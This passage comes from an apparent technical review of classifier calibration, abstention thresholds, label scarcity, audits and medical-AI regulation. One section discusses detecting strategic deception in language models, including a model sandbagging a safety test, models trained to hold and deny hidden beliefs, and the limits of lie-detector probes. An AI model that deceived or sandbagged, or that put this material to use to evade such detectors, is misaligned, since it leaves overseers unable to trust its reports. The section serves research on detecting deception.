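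Isotonic regression and temperature scaling both worked on the terrain classifier and both did harm on the segmentation model, so the difference in results comes from the models. The paper's abstract can suggest otherwise, because it contrasts the success of isotonic regression on the terrain classifier with the failure of temperature scaling on the segmentation model.

The terrain classifier was overconfident by a similar amount in both domains, so one correction suited both. The segmentation model was right on 54% of the scored pixels in simulation, and temperature scaling lowered its confidence to match that accuracy. On the real photographs, it was right on 98.5% of the scored pixels, and its confidence before correction was near 1. The correction from simulation reduced that confidence to roughly 0.34.

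Even the segmentation model's uncorrected ECE of 0.035 is misleading, because it covers only the pixels the model labelled. These made up 1% of the pixels in the real photographs, down from 6% in simulation. A robot operator could read the low ECE as evidence of reliability when the model had left nearly the whole scene unlabelled. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of pixels labelled, alongside calibration.

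All the images show a single arena, and the terrain classifier's 11,413 real patches come from 72 photographs. When the researchers resampled whole images, the small rise in the classifier's uncorrected ECE, from 0.385 to 0.403, was within the range of chance, but the corrections had far larger effects.

### Updating thresholds during use

A developer who can obtain labels during deployment does not have to keep the original threshold. Brom and Weigang simulated this with Laya, but not with Jev, on streams of 9,000 requests in which conditions changed partway through. The system learned the correct label for every request it sent to review and for a random 5% of the answers it accepted. The table shows how often accuracy among accepted answers was below the 95% target after the change, measured over blocks of 500 requests:

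| Response | New topics appear | Portuguese changes to English | Two pairs of labels swap meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 26% | 62% |
| Retrain when a monitor detects a problem | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Reset the threshold every 500 requests | 37% | 0% | 21% |

The change of language did almost no harm, and retraining on a schedule made results worse. Resetting the threshold worked best under the two harmful changes, new topics and swapped labels, but it still missed the target in more than a third of blocks after new topics appeared. It also sent many more requests to review and used 302 labels per 1,000 requests with new topics and 572 with swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the monitored system.

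Brom and Weigang's preregistered test did not support the claim that the monitored system would cost less than the best alternative. One weakness was that the monitor reacted slowly. It relied on labels for about 25 randomly chosen accepted answers per block, and its first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels swapped.

Priye and colleagues found monitoring slow as well. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked for trouble at 40 points. With a conditional shift of 2.5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small shifts are hard to detect from few labels because a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the error rate adds only two or three errors per 100 labelled cases, which could easily be chance. A monitor can limit how long a problem lasts, but the classifier will have acted on many cases before the alarm.

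### A sepsis alert checked on local patients

The best-known check of a deployed system examined a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, supplied the model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures how well the score ranks patients with sepsis above those without it.

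*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

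Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to a change in patients alone. Either cause makes the vendor's figure a poor guide to how the model will perform at a particular hospital. Epic disputed the findings. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that the company had revised the model, changed its definition of onset, and begun advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it with patients.

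## Domains where correct labels are missing or disputed

The same sepsis alert could be right under Epic's definition of onset but wrong under the Michigan researchers' definition. Calibration error, selective risk and certificates all compare answers with correct labels, so they depend on how correct labels are defined.

Some labels are missing only because they are expensive. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is malignant, so calibration is well defined even for lesions that nobody biopsies. A developer deploying the classifier at a new hospital can buy labels for a random sample of cases, or estimate accuracy without them by making assumptions about how the data differ from the training data. On other questions, experts disagree about the same case and no further test can decide between them. Calibration can then be measured against the majority answer or against a typical expert's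 answer, and a classifier can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. For still other questions, such as whether an AI system is trying to deceive its user, nobody has a reliable way to assign labels, so a developer can measure calibration only against a substitute for the correct label.

### Calibration when experts disagree

Let *Y*ₘₐⱼ be the label that most experts choose, and *Y*ₒₙₑ the label that one expert, picked at random, would choose. The two kinds of calibration are

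$$P(\hat{Y} = Y_{\text{maj}} \mid C = c) = c \qquad\qquad P(\hat{Y} = Y_{\text{one}} \mid C = c) = c$$

Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.95 on 100 lesions. Dermatologists agree about 60 of them and split 70 to 30 on the rest:

| Lesions | Number | Confidence | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with a random dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed | 60 | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| Disputed | 40 | 0.95 | 95% | 68% |
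| All | 100 | 0.95 | 95% | 84% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated to the majority label, but on the 40 disputed lesions its confidence overstates agreement with a typical dermatologist by 27 points. It gives the majority label on 38 of them, where 70% of dermatologists agree with it, and the minority label on 2, where 30% do. Lowering its confidence to 0.68 on these lesions would fix that, but the usual ECE would then count it as underconfident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes the same problem for a model that gives 0.62 confidence when people split 62/25/13.

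Which version to use depends on whether the question has a correct answer independent of people's opinions. If a biopsy could settle the diagnosis, the dermatologists' vote is itself a kind of confidence score that needs checking. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines vote shares as calibrated if, for example, an option with 60% of the votes is correct 60% of the time. Other questions, such as how rude a message is, may have no answer beyond people's judgements. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that classifiers should then learn the spread of opinion, because disagreement often reflects real differences in perception.

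*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* compared fitting a temperature to majority labels with fitting it to the full spread of human labels. It used photographs with about 51 labels each, and sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. For each of nine combinations of model and data, it fitted a temperature each way and compared the resulting probabilities with the spread of labels on other cases. The majority-label temperature gave a worse Brier score in all nine, by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs.

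The second temperature was chosen to minimize that score, so the direction of this result is unsurprising. The size of the gap for sentences is hard to interpret because the two temperatures were chosen using different examples. This difference must account for part of the gap, since on one of the two sentence collections, the majority-label temperature left an ECE of 0.15 to 0.24 even against majority labels, while the other temperature left about 0.05.

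*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* fits both temperatures on the same examples, which avoids this problem. Measured against a randomly chosen person's label, the temperature fitted to majority labels gave an ECE of 4.3% for one photograph classifier and 10.6% for one sentence model. Fitting the temperature to the spread of labels reduced these to 1.5% and 3.2%.

Fitting to majority labels can do harm. In an artificial example from the same work, people split 70 to 30 on one of three clusters of cases. Temperature scaling cut the ECE against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against a random person's label from 6.3% to 9.6%. The majority label was always the same in the disputed cluster, so temperature scaling raised confidence there. Majority labels still help when a model starts out very overconfident. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found that ordinary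 temperature scaling closed half the gap between a model's probabilities and people's ratings of cyberbullying. A small correction fitted to the spread of ratings closed most of the rest.

The remedy is cheap if developers keep individual labels. If *π*ₖ is the share of people who choose label *k*, the expected log loss on one random person's label *a* is

$$E_{a \sim \pi}\left[-\ln p_a\right] = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln p_k$$

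This loss is the same as the one given by the full spread of labels, so one random label per case was enough to fit a temperature almost as well as all 51 labels. With only 200 cases the result would be noisier, but a developer with three labels per lesion should still not reduce them to a majority vote before calibrating.

If dermatologists split 70 to 30 on a lesion, a classifier whose confidence matched the spread of opinion would be at most 0.70 confident, so it would send the lesion to review. A single reviewer would add only one more opinion, so the hospital might need a panel.

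### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Strategic deception means systematically trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. For example, an AI system might deliberately do badly on a safety test so that its developer releases it. Many proposed detectors are probes, small classifiers that take the numbers a language model computes internally and return a score. Checking whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of deception requires collecting responses with that score and counting how many are deceptive.

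Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to evaluate such a detector. A false statement can be a mistake, a habit or a lie, depending on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They define a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and a model that only writes text takes no separate actions that could contradict its words.

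Apparent deception may be a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, the model may do so without aiming to mislead them. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the user knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

An answer labeled dishonest may also be role-play. In one case from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent whom the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described its character's posture and steady voice, as a novel would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but an author doesn't deceive readers by writing a character who lies.

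Finally, the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found that getting it to drop that identity was very hard. But it almost always dropped characters from MASK when told to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have believed it was Qwen, and if so, labelling its claim a lie would be a mistake.

### Five workarounds

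Researchers could ignore intent and try to detect *known falsehoods*, which are statements the model believes to be untrue. These are easier to produce than strategic deception. But the label still depends on what the model believes, so Smith and colleagues expect versions of all three problems to return. Anthropic adds that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false.

Written reasoning is a more direct source of labels. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a written plan to deceive usually makes the label clear. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but incomplete. Deception without a written plan would get the label "honest", so the data could not show whether a detector responds to deception or only to written plans to deceive. Future models may also plan without writing anything readable.

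A third approach is to train a known belief into a model, and then train the model to deny it. The difficulty is checking that the belief took hold, which Smith and colleagues think is much the same problem as establishing that a model holds any other belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

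Researchers can also look for deception in ordinary use, especially by models acting as agents, whose actions may contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, but warn that natural cases have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and that current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use.

The last option is to *train detectors on simple cases and hope that they generalize*. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently test whether this has worked, though they do not predict that it will fail. They argue that developers need such evidence before responding to a detector's alarm with a costly step, such as pausing a deployment. They regard all five approaches as useful and none as a complete solution.

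### Whether simple cases generalize

The best reply to their argument is that a detector could generalize to strategic deception before anyone can label it. Many machine learning methods work beyond their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The study had three language models play characters such as a flat-earther, and tested whether probes could separate the characters' false statements from the models' normal, correct answers.

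Many earlier probes did badly when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt. One reason was that they partly tracked whether the model was following instructions. In a test where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, including cases where the instructions required a false answer. Its AUROC for the characters' statements was 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.90 on all three models.

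This shows that a probe trained on simple facts can also detect quite different falsehoods. However, von Klinski and colleagues count any contradiction of the model's normal answer as a lie, even in role-play, so the result is weak evidence about intent.

In a harder test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief, or follow a hidden policy, and deny it. One set acted as though the user was female, for example by using feminine forms in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the belief, and checked some of the models on tasks outside their training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

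| Detector | Lies the prompt asked for | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. They acknowledge that the test is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

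Part of the drop came from the thresholds. The first probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. *AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters even when ranking is excellent. Its probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 against a judge's labels, but caught 56.8% of the falsified reports at a threshold set for 2% false alarms and only 18.9% at 1%.

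Deception may also have no single signal that a probe can detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes on ten deception datasets. The best general-purpose probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797.

To test the hope properly, researchers would have to freeze a detector and its threshold, then apply them to lies that another team had produced in a different way and verified without the detector. Ideally, that team would also train its models to evade detection. Smith and colleagues suggest games in which players gain by lying. When two equally capable models play and only one has the detector, that model should win more than half the time if the detector helps. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual statements. The detector might simply learn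 which role in the game tends to lie, so it would need testing on other games too. Even then, a higher win rate would show that the scores are useful, but not that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of deception.

### Labels written by a language model

When human labels are scarce, a developer can use a language model to generate labelled data. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained Laya on 2,818 messages that Qwen3.8-27B had written to fit given labels. Qwen then labelled each message without seeing the intended label, and the researchers discarded any message where the two labels differed. This check removes many errors, but not those that Qwen makes in both passes.

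After training, Laya agreed with 86.9% of the labels on 1,065 new messages from the same source. Khan and Misri then changed some of the training labels and trained it again, leaving the test labels alone:

| Training labels changed | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
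| 20%, to an easily confused label | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

With 10% of labels changed, ECE and accuracy hardly moved, but the model went from overconfident to underconfident. A developer who looked only at ECE would miss this shift, even though it would cause a fixed threshold to send more cases to review. The training program fits temperatures on a calibration sample taken from the same data, so that sample also contained wrong labels, and the experiment can't separate their effect on the temperatures from their effect on training. Each result with changed labels comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri say their results show nothing about human labels.

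Those changes left the test labels alone, but in practice the same model often writes the test labels too. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.95 on 1,000 messages, and a language model supplies the labels used to test it:

| Language model's label | Classifier's answer | Messages | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 900 | Right |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 50 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Wrong |
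| Right | Wrong | 40 | Wrong |

The test gives an accuracy of 95%, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. Its true accuracy is 91%. In general,

$$\text{measured} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong label}) - P(\text{only the classifier is right})$$

When a model supplies the labels, any labelling errors that the classifier shares make it look more accurate than it is and hide overconfidence, while those it does not share make it look less accurate. A classifier that learned from the labelling model is likely to share many of its errors. Collecting more labels from that model would give a more precise estimate of the classifier's agreement with it, not of the classifier's accuracy, and a certificate based on those labels would guarantee only agreement.

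Khan and Misri compared the test labels, which came from a language model, with labels from a model of another family. The two sets differed on 3.5% of messages. Laya's accuracy was about 86% against the second model's labels, compared with 87% against the original ones. The small difference is somewhat reassuring, but this comparison can't reveal errors that both language models make.

People often save effort by reviewing only the cases where the classifier and the labelling model disagree. In the example, this would correct 10 labels and raise the measured accuracy to 96%, even further from the true accuracy. A better check is to have people label a random sample that includes cases of agreement. A random 120 of the 950 agreements would contain about 6 shared errors. Researchers who use a language model to label deception cannot yet run this check, because people have no reliable way to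 assign those labels either.

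## Deciding whether to deploy

The remaining premise in the case for deployment is that the classifier is accurate enough, given the consequences of its errors. To judge this, the developer needs to know, besides the error rate, how serious those consequences are, what reviews cost, how many cases there will be, how well people handle them now, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

### The same error rate in two uses

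Suppose two classifiers each have a certificate that at most 2% of their accepted answers are wrong. One sorts customers' messages, and the other sorts photographs of skin lesions. At present people handle every case, and they make mistakes too. Let *r* be the classifier's error rate on the cases it accepts, *h* people's error rate on the same cases, *C*ₑ the cost of an error and *C*ᵣ the cost of a review. A case costs *rC*ₑ on average if the classifier handles it and *C*ᵣ + *hC*ₑ if a person does, so the classifier is cheaper when

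$$r < h + \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

Chow's rule for abstaining is similar but assumes that reviewers are always right. With invented costs, the two uses compare as follows:

| | Messages | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | $1 | $50 |
| Average cost of an error | $5 | $20,000 |
| People's error rate | 3% | 1% |
| Cost per 1,000 cases, people | $1,150 | $250,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 cases, classifier wrong on 2% | $100 | $400,000 |
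| Break-even error rate | 23% | 1.25% |

The certificate justifies using the message classifier but not the lesion classifier. The lesion classifier's true error rate may be below 1.25%, which would make it worth using, but showing that would take at least 239 accepted cases without an error.

The break-even rate also shows how much a change of domain matters. The message classifier would still save money if it were wrong ten times as often as its certificate allows, so the company can reasonably start with little evidence about its new messages, whereas the hospital has no such margin.

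A fair comparison with people requires their error rate on the cases that the classifier accepts, which are mostly easy ones. Dermatologists who are wrong about 4% of all lesions might be wrong about only 1% of the accepted ones. If the classifier is wrong about 2% of the accepted lesions, comparing that with 4% would make it look better than the dermatologists when it is worse.

The number of cases matters because some costs are fixed. If setting up and certifying the message classifier costs $20,000, the company recovers that after about 19,000 accepted messages. At 500 a month, this would take more than three years.

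Finally, a company can learn from a complaint that the classifier misdirected a message, and forward it the next day. A patient wrongly sent home may return only when the cancer has spread, and by then the classifier may have dismissed thousands of other lesions. A hospital could reduce this risk, for example, by using the classifier to move suspicious lesions up the queue while dermatologists still look at all of them.

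### What a few local labels buy

If dermatologists label a random sample of the images accepted at the second hospital, the developer no longer needs to assume anything about how the two hospitals differ. Suppose they label 59 images. If accuracy above the threshold is 98.3%, as in the original sample, they should find about one error. If it has fallen to 90%, they should find about six, and the chance of finding none is only 0.2%. At $50 an image, the check costs $2,950, far less than the assumed cost of one error. It gives little information about accuracy on phone photographs or malignant lesions separately, because 59 images contain few of either.

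With more labels, the hospital could also try to improve the confidence score before setting a threshold. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied this choice with five general-purpose models that answer questions about medical images. The study changed only the probes that supplied the confidence scores, not the models. The original probes had been trained on everyday photographs. One option used all the local labels to certify a threshold for the original probe. The other used half to train a new probe and half to certify its threshold. The aim was an error rate of at most 20% among accepted answers.

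The table shows the share of answers each option could accept on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, with 1,000 labelled questions and one type of probe:

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Original probe, certified threshold | New probe, certified threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
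| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With 500 labels, keeping the original probe was better for Qwen. It could accept 48.7% of answers, while the new probe could accept only 5.1% because training had left just 250 labels for certification. Keeping the original probe tended to work better when its scores were already good and labels were few. With enough labels, training a new probe could allow some answers to be certified where the original probes certified none. On pathology images, when one threshold had to serve all five models, the original probes certified nothing at any label budget, while a new probe certified 11.4% of answers with 2,500 labels.

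Using a fixed threshold of 0.8, which requires no labels, was risky. It exceeded the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and probe where it accepted any answers. Good calibration also didn't predict a high share of certified answers. The probe with the lowest ECE on SLAKE, 3.1%, certified 7.6% of answers across the five models, while two simple scores that aren't probabilities certified 11.5%.

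None of this is close to clinical use. Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose the 20% limit as an illustration, and nothing met a 5% limit in any of 462 settings. A language model judged which answers were right, and no clinician checked its judgements. The SLAKE test questions were about images that also appeared in the calibration half. When the researchers required a guarantee for new images, the original probe no longer certified anything across the five models, while the new probe still certified 30.6%.

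They also trained a simple classifier that used only the text of each question. On SLAKE it ranked answers better than the original probe, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.695. Much of the new probe's better ranking may therefore come from learning which kinds of question the models answer correctly. A hospital that asks different questions might not get the same benefit.

### Random audits of accepted cases

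After deployment, reviewers see every case below the threshold but none above it, so their corrections don't measure accuracy on the accepted cases. To measure that, the hospital has to label a random sample of them.

Suppose the classifier accepts 6,000 images a month and dermatologists audit 2% of them, or 120. At the original error rate of 1 in 60, they should find about two errors. If the hospital investigates whenever they find five or more, it will have a false alarm in about one month in 20. It will notice a rise to 5% errors in the first month about 72% of the time, and a rise to 10% more than 99% of the time. By the end of that month, a 5% error rate will have produced about 300 errors.

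Audits can concentrate on the cases that cause most concern, as long as the calculation allows for it. If a case *i* has probability *qᵢ* of an audit, each error found counts 1/*qᵢ* times:

$$\widehat{\text{error rate}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{\mathbf{1}(\hat{Y}_i \ne Y_i)}{q_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of accepted cases. Suppose the hospital audits 10% of 1,000 phone photographs and finds six errors, and audits 1% of 5,000 dermatoscope photographs and finds one. The estimate is 6 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 160 errors in 6,000 cases, or 2.7%. Ignoring the different audit rates would give 7 errors in 150 audited cases, or 4.7%.

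Dermatologists should label audited images without seeing the classifier's answer, since a confident answer may sway them and hide errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

A hospital with few labels and many unlabelled images can combine them, using a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from an older technique in survey sampling. Another model predicts whether each of the classifier's answers is right, and the labelled cases show how far those predictions are off on average. If *f* is the prediction and *A* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is

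$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - A_i\bigr)$$

The first term averages the predictions over *N* unlabelled cases, and the second subtracts their average error on *n* labelled ones. An approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-A}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the prediction errors and of the predictions.

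Suppose the second hospital has 10,000 unlabelled images and 200 labelled ones. A larger model also classifies every image, and *f* is 1 where it agrees with the classifier and 0 where it doesn't. The labelled images show:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model agrees | 169 | 8 | 177 |
| Larger model disagrees | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

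The larger model agrees with the classifier on 88% of the unlabelled images. On the 200 labelled images, agreement overstates accuracy by 2.5 points, so the estimated accuracy is 85.5%. The margin of error is 3.3 points, compared with 4.8 using the labelled images alone. Matching that margin without the larger model would take about 425 labels.

The gain depends on the quality of the predictions. If the hospital instead used the classifier's own confidence, and the classifier was right on 94% of the half of the images it scored at 0.98 and 78% of the half it scored at 0.86, the margin would shrink only from 4.8 to 4.7 points.

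Poor predictions can make an estimate less accurate than one from labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a benchmark test with 100 labels in which the basic method had nearly three times the squared error of labels alone. A tuned version avoids most of this risk by multiplying every prediction by a weight *λ*, where 0 ignores the predictions and 1 gives the basic method. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one keeps its variance no higher than that of labels alone.

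The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so the 200 labels must come from a random sample of the second hospital's images. The first hospital's labels can't replace them. The interval also uses a normal approximation, which is unreliable when errors are rare. Angelopoulos and colleagues give other versions that don't need the approximation.

### Starting without labels

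A hospital that has no labels yet can still proceed in several ways:

| Approach | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier without acting on its answers | Coverage, technical faults, and disagreements with present practice | Computing and delay, while people still do all the work |
| Have a person review every answer at first | Errors that reviewers notice, and the time each review takes | A review for every case, and the risk that reviewers defer to the classifier |
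| Accept only inputs like those in the sample | How many inputs fall outside it | Lower coverage, perhaps mostly for particular groups of patients |
| Don't deploy | Nothing new about the classifier | The errors and delays of present practice |

Running the classifier silently can reveal more than it first seems to. If the classifier is wrong, either it disagrees with the dermatologist or the dermatologist is wrong too. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. With a disagreement rate *d*, the classifier's error rate must therefore satisfy

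$$d - h \;\le\; r \;\le\; d + h$$

If the classifier and dermatologists disagree on 4% of the images above the threshold, and dermatologists are wrong on 1% of the images above the threshold, the classifier is wrong on between 3% and 5% of them. The hospital could then rule out the lesion classifier, because even 3% is above its break-even rate of 1.25%. This calculation still requires the dermatologists' error rate, which has to come from biopsies or long follow-up.

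Reviewing every answer protects patients only if reviewers catch the mistakes. Someone who has just confirmed 200 correct answers may not check the next one carefully. The hospital can test this by having reviewers classify some images before they see the classifier's answer.

Restricting inputs can protect against a change in the mix of images, but not against a change in which diagnosis goes with the same kind of image. For example, rejecting phone photographs would help if the second hospital differs only in using more of them.

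It is sensible to run the lesion classifier silently at first, then have people review every answer, and let it act alone only once local labels support that. The message company could skip the first two steps and begin with a random audit, because its errors do little harm and are easy to correct. Not deploying is the best choice when errors are irreversible and nobody can supply reliable labels, unless present practice is clearly worse.

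### When a provisional estimate helps

Developers often have an estimate of accuracy from unlabelled data before they have any labels. The argument for using it is that people without an estimate rely on something worse, such as how confident an answer sounds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. They also point out that systems of linked AI agents use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop, so one component's overconfident error can spread to the next.

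The opposing worry is that a precise estimate can make checking against real labels look unnecessary. With enough images, the developer's estimate of 92% accuracy would have a tiny margin of error even if it were badly wrong. A manager who saw that margin might well decide not to collect the 59 labels. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that people can over-trust even a certificate based on local labels, since it no longer applies once the scanner or patients change.

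Both arguments are right, but they apply to different decisions. An estimate of 70% is a good reason to delay deploying the classifier, since the hospital loses only some time if the estimate is wrong. An estimate of 92% is a weaker reason to let the classifier act alone, because patients could be harmed if it is wrong. Developers could reduce this risk by stating the assumption with the figure, as in "92%, estimated without local labels and assuming confidence is as reliable here as at the first hospital".

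### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding draft guidance for medical AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that validation data sufficiently represent the population a device is meant for, and that test data generally come from different sites than the development data. Relying on a single site is generally not appropriate, while three geographically diverse US sites may be. Under the draft, manufacturers should also report results for subgroups and explain any calibration of the output and how they chose any thresholds. For devices that help clinicians read images, the main evidence is usually a study comparing clinicians with and without the device.

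According to MedTech Dive, Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said algorithms must be trained on data reflecting the intended population and should be validated in it. That population is everyone the device is for, not the patients of each hospital that buys it. A classifier could do well at three test sites and badly at a fourth hospital, which would still need its own check.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing it was a top priority for the next 12 months. In August, the FDA (2026) had also asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The paper considers risk in terms of how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for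 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comparison of messages and lesions depends on the same two factors. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* stresses that the paper sets no expectations about evidence.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Recital 74* adds that the accuracy level should be judged in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 sets no minimum level and does not mention calibration. It also does not specify the population on which accuracy should be measured, but Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

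These rules do not apply yet. A July 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes a grace period for models already on the market. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly.

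The amendment also allows more testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, subject to safeguards, which could give a hospital a legal route to a staged trial. Providers must still monitor their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans.
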